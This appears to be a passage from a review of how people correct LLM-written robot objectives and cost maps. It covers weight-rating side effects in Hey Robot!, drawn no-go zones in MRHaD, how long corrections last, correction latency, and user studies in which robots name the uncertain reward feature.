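A large language model can revise an objective without examples that pair corrections with costs. It takes the reward code it wrote earlier and the person's complaint, and writes new code. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this by teaching their simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk. They gave four instructions, watching the robot after each one, and it ended up walking backwards on its back legs. This was a single demonstration, and they gave no success rate for it.

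Two of their 17 scored tasks did include follow-up instructions. In one, the robot lifts a paw and then has to lift it higher. In the other, it lifts one front paw, then the diagonally opposite paw, and then has to spin fast with both still raised. The second task tests whether a new instruction undoes the earlier ones. But the researchers wrote the follow-ups in advance, so nobody was responding to what the robot had done.

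In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), non-experts taught robots 78 tasks by typing into a chat window beside a simulation. Google's language model PaLM 2 answered each message with reward code, which the optimizer from Language to Rewards ran immediately. The users decided when the robot had succeeded. Successful sessions took two to three messages on average, and failed ones took five to six. Training the model further on these conversations reduced the average number of corrections from 2.4 to 1.9.

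These figures show that people without training can steer a robot through reward code they don't have to read. They are weaker evidence about side effects, because users rated each response by whether it dealt with their latest message. A response could earn a good rating while breaking something they had asked for earlier.

Ismail and colleagues also measured the effect of human feedback, but most of it didn't concern the objective. They compared NARRATE without help, with one message from a person after the model had listed the sub-tasks, and with an expert supplying the sub-tasks. Two experts did five runs each. The success rate rose with the message and was highest with the experts, though the paper shows the rates only in a bar chart. With both kinds of help, the person corrected the list of sub-tasks, and GPT-4 still wrote the objective and constraints for each one.

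Helping with the plan made sense because planning errors accounted for 30 of the 42 percentage points of failure in the earlier simulations of the L task. A person who repaired every plan might have raised success from 58% to 88%. The paper gives one example of correcting the objective itself, in which a user asks for double the speed and the model multiplies the time in the objective by two.

### Asking for one thing and changing another

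Side effects are easier to study in *Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by some of the researchers who built the car for the dizzy passenger. A user gives instructions to a mobile robot as it drives. GPT-4o-mini first decides whether the current cost function can express the request. If it can't, the model writes a new cost function. Otherwise, the model rates the importance of every cost term from 0 to 10, and the system divides each rating by the average, as in the car.

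Changing one rating therefore changes every weight. Suppose there are five terms, all rated 5, so every weight is 1. If the model raises one rating to 10, the average becomes 6, that term's weight rises to 1.67 and the other four fall to 0.83. Those four keep the same proportions to each other. Multiplying a whole cost function by a constant doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, so dividing by the average does no harm by itself. It would matter if the cost function also had a term with a fixed weight, because the division would change how much the other terms count relative to it.

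The greater risk is that the model rates every term again at each request. When asked to "be smoother", it chose unsuitable weights in 2 of 10 attempts. It raised the ratings for gentle acceleration and turning, but raised those for staying on the path even more. If the acceleration and turning ratings go from 5 to 6, the two path ratings go from 5 to 8, and speed stays at 5, the average rises to 6.6. The weights on acceleration and turning then fall from 1 to 0.91. A user who saw only the acceleration and turning ratings rise from 5 to 6 would think the system had done what was asked.

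Having the model write a new cost function carried other risks. In one of ten attempts to maximise the distance to the nearest person, the model wrote a cost that minimised it. In another test, it once wrote the safe distance into the code as a fixed number instead of an adjustable setting, so later changes to the settings would not have affected it.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues then measured the robot's driving in a simulated corridor with pedestrians, ten times for each instruction. These are averages:

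| Added instruction | Speed (m/s) | Duration (s) | Smallest distance to a pedestrian (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 14.1 | 0.22 |
| "Drive quickly" | 2.56 | 13.7 | 0.19 |
| "Drive carefully" | 1.38 | 24.1 | 0.15 |
| In a factory without humans | 2.55 | 13.8 | 0.33 |
| In a hospital | 1.41 | 23.6 | 0.25 |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 | 19.8 | 1.16 |

When told to drive carefully, the robot slowed by almost half but passed closer to people than before. When told there were no people, it kept more than twice that distance. The word "carefully" evidently affected speed and smoothness, but nothing made the robot keep its usual clearance, so anyone who wanted more room would have had to ask for it.

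The request for 1.5 metres had by far the largest effect on distance, but the distance still fell short of 1.5 metres because other costs can outweigh the cost of being too close. The formula may also be at fault. The paper prints a cost term, written by the model for a similar request, that compares the square of the distance with the safe distance. If the corridor runs used the same term, a setting of 1.5 would put the threshold at √1.5, or about 1.22 metres. As printed, the term also penalises the robot for being beyond the threshold instead of inside it, which may be a misprint.

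None of the 60 runs ended in a collision. The engineers had made collision avoidance a constraint, and the language model could change only the cost. The paper also describes a laboratory demonstration in which a user kept giving instructions to a real robot among four pedestrians, but it produced no comparable measurements.

### Drawing on the map

People who edit a map directly don't need a language model to interpret their correction. *MRHaD* (Taki, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) lets people draw no-go zones for a mobile robot while wearing a headset that adds virtual objects to their view of the room. The user pinches finger and thumb together, traces an outline on the floor and lets go. The system then marks the cells inside the outline as occupied in the robot's costmap, so the planner treats them like a wall.

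Sixteen participants, most with little experience of such headsets, used both this interface and a laptop version in which they drew the zones with a mouse. They had to enclose either one obstacle or three, and the robot then drove to its goal.

| Layout | Robot reached the goal, headset | Robot reached the goal, laptop |
|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Three obstacles | 11 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

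Both versions let people add and delete zones, so the difference came from where people drew. On the laptop, they had to work out which part of a flat map matched the place in front of them. Participants in Sanneman and colleagues' study had similar trouble when a heat map was separate from the grid they had to plan on.

The drawings also covered free floor, which the robot could then no longer use. In the layout with one obstacle, only 33.5% of the area that a typical participant marked with the mouse was obstacle, compared with 69.3% with the headset. But the headset seemed to make the depth of a tall, distant obstacle hard to judge, some participants found it physically uncomfortable, and it didn't save a significant amount of time.

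This is good evidence that people can correct a costmap if they can draw on the room itself. However, the map was two-dimensional, and each cell was only occupied, free or unknown. Drawing around a vase in VoxPoser's three-dimensional grid would be harder, and choosing a value between 0 and 1 for each cell would be harder still.

People may also prefer drawing to talking. In a user study in *Mobile Robot Navigation Using Hand-Drawn Maps* (2025), participants either sketched a map and a route for a robot or gave it spoken directions. The net promoter score, which is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, was +10 for sketching and −80 for speaking. But participants had three minutes to sketch and only one attempt to speak, so the comparison favoured sketching. They were also giving instructions, not correcting an existing map.

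### How long a correction lasts

A zone drawn directly on VoxPoser's map would disappear within a fifth of a second, when the stored code generates the next map. An edit to the code lasts longer, but only until the end of the phase, because each phase has its own maps. If somebody raises the radius around the vase from 10 to 20 centimetres while the hand is reaching for the handle, the code for pulling the drawer open may still use 10 centimetres.

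Taki and colleagues solved the first problem by storing the zones separately from the robot's own map. Each zone has a number and a list of corners. To delete one, the system redraws the others on the original map, so removing a zone around a box leaves the zone around the vase in place. Zones remain after a restart and stay until a person deletes them, which suits a staircase better than a box left in the hall for an afternoon.

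How long a correction should last depends on what the person meant, which is often unclear from the words alone. Sharma and colleagues' system treats "go slower" as permanent and "go to the left of the bottle" as temporary. Someone who says "go slower" as the hand passes the vase may want the normal speed back afterwards, but the published algorithm has no step for removing such a request. It starts each task with an empty list of requests, so a person who never wants the arm near glass would have to say so for every task.

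A correction can also be lost without anyone cancelling it. Liang and colleagues point out that a language model can use feedback only while it fits in the text the model can process at once. In a long session, the request about the vase may drop out of that text, and the next reward the model writes may ignore it. A list of corrections beside the map would let people see which ones still apply and delete any of them.

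### Arriving in time

Frequent replanning helps the robot respond quickly to a new objective, but a person still needs time to notice a problem and react. VoxPoser plans five times a second, so if that takes the person three seconds, the robot has made 15 plans in the meantime. At 20 centimetres a second, the hand would cover the 40-centimetre direct route to the handle in two seconds, passing the vase before the person did anything.

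The language model adds its own delay. In *Hey Robot!*, a request that changed only the weights took about 3 seconds to process, and one that needed a new cost function took about 7. At its usual speed in the simulated corridor, the robot would travel about 7.5 metres of the 35-metre route in the first case and 17 in the second. Faster models would shorten the processing, but not the additional seconds a person needs to see the problem and put it into words.

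Corrections in words are therefore better made before the robot moves. In Liang and colleagues' study, a typical exchange took 56 seconds, most of which the user spent watching the simulated robot. The model took only two or three seconds to write the code. That delay is acceptable in simulation, where a mistake can't break a real vase. In the drawer example, a person could watch the planned motion in simulation, ask for more room around the vase, and watch again before letting the real arm start.

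Once the arm is moving, stopping it is the most realistic option. A button that signals the controller directly can do this within a fraction of a second. A spoken "stop" would probably take several seconds if the system handled it like any other request in *Hey Robot!*. Stopping is also the bluntest option, since it ends everything the robot was doing, and it isn't always safe, because an arm that freezes while tilting a teapot keeps pouring. A stop gives the person time to think, but it doesn't correct the objective, so the robot will repeat the mistake when it resumes.

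### Knowing what to correct

A person who sees a robot arm heading for a vase knows something is wrong, but may not know which part of the objective to change. Two user studies from 2026 tested whether it helps if the robot names the part it is unsure of. The robots in both studies learned their rewards from people's demonstrations and choices, not from a language model, so the results apply here only by analogy.

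*Robots That Know What to Ask* reports a study in which 12 participants guided a real arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug of coffee. The arm had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. The robot's reward was poorly specified for one of these features. Every participant gave corrective demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot move according to its current reward, and after the robot named the uncertain feature.

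The researchers measured the change in quality of the motions that the robot would choose using the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range from worst to best. Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants had watched the robot. The difference between conditions was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), and condition explained about 58% of the variation once other factors were set aside (partial eta squared of about 0.58). The improvement when the robot named the feature was still only about 2% of the scale.

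Corrections made the reward slightly worse on average in two of the three conditions. Watching the robot didn't help, and participants who had watched it often misidentified the feature that needed work. Much of the benefit of having the robot name the feature came from how it learned afterwards. Because it had told people what to concentrate on, it could make their demonstrations count more for that feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Having the robot name the feature didn't significantly reduce the workload either, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it.

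*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the demonstrations with choices. Another 12 participants picked the better of two simulated motions, ten times per task. The robot either started from everything it had inferred from earlier demonstrations, or discarded its conclusions about the poorly covered feature and focused its questions on that feature. The study also varied whether the robot told participants which feature to concentrate on.

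Both changes improved the learned reward, with a partial eta squared of 0.920 for the better starting point and 0.867 for naming the feature. They also reinforced each other (0.582). This time, naming the feature reduced the workload (0.598) and made the questions easier to answer (0.582). Participants still didn't clearly prefer it, and some disliked having to ignore the other features.

They had a point, because concentrating on one feature can have side effects. In the study with the real arm, people's demonstrations became less consistent on the features the robot hadn't named. In simulations by Merker and colleagues with one uncertain feature, the reward improved over the first few answers and then got worse. The answers taught the robot about that feature, but not how to balance it against the others.

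A language model that writes objectives could do something similar by listing what the instruction left open. Before the robot opened the drawer, the model might list the distance to keep from the vase as unspecified, so the person would know what to correct while there was still time. But in both user studies the researchers made sure that the robot named the right feature, and a language model might name the wrong one. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, when the robot wrongly treated a well-covered feature as uncertain, it discarded something it had already learned and started with a worse reward.
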